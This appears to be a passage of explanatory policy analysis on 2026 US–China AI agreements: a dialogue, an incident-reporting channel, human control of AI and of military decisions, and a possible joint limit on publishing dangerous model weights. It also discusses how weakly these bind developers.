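|---|---|---|
| September | Dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | The United States announced both |
| November | "Joint guardrails" | Trump said the leaders agreed that some were needed, without details |
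| November | Human control of AI | China's account endorsed it as a general aim |
| November | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed, but no written statement included it |

Axios reported the September announcement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two accounts of the November talks come from Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent's remark comes from Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

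None of this requires a company to test a model, report on it or delay its release. The military point concerns armed forces, and almost any developer could claim to keep its models under human control. Neither country has to match the other's restraint. According to 刘, Anthropic has postponed the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January to work on safeguards. DeepSeek is free to continue its own work during those two months.

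The incident channel could be the most useful result. In July, American and British evaluators could do no more than publish their findings on Kimi K3. With a working channel, they could send such findings privately to Chinese officials, who have the power to stop a release. Those officials would have to trust the tests, but they might suspect the United States of trying to hold back a competitor.

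A joint limit on publishing dangerous weights would be easier to verify than a limit on training, because anyone can see whether a company has put a model online. It would have to bind American companies too, including Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection, whose open models Congress wants to promote.
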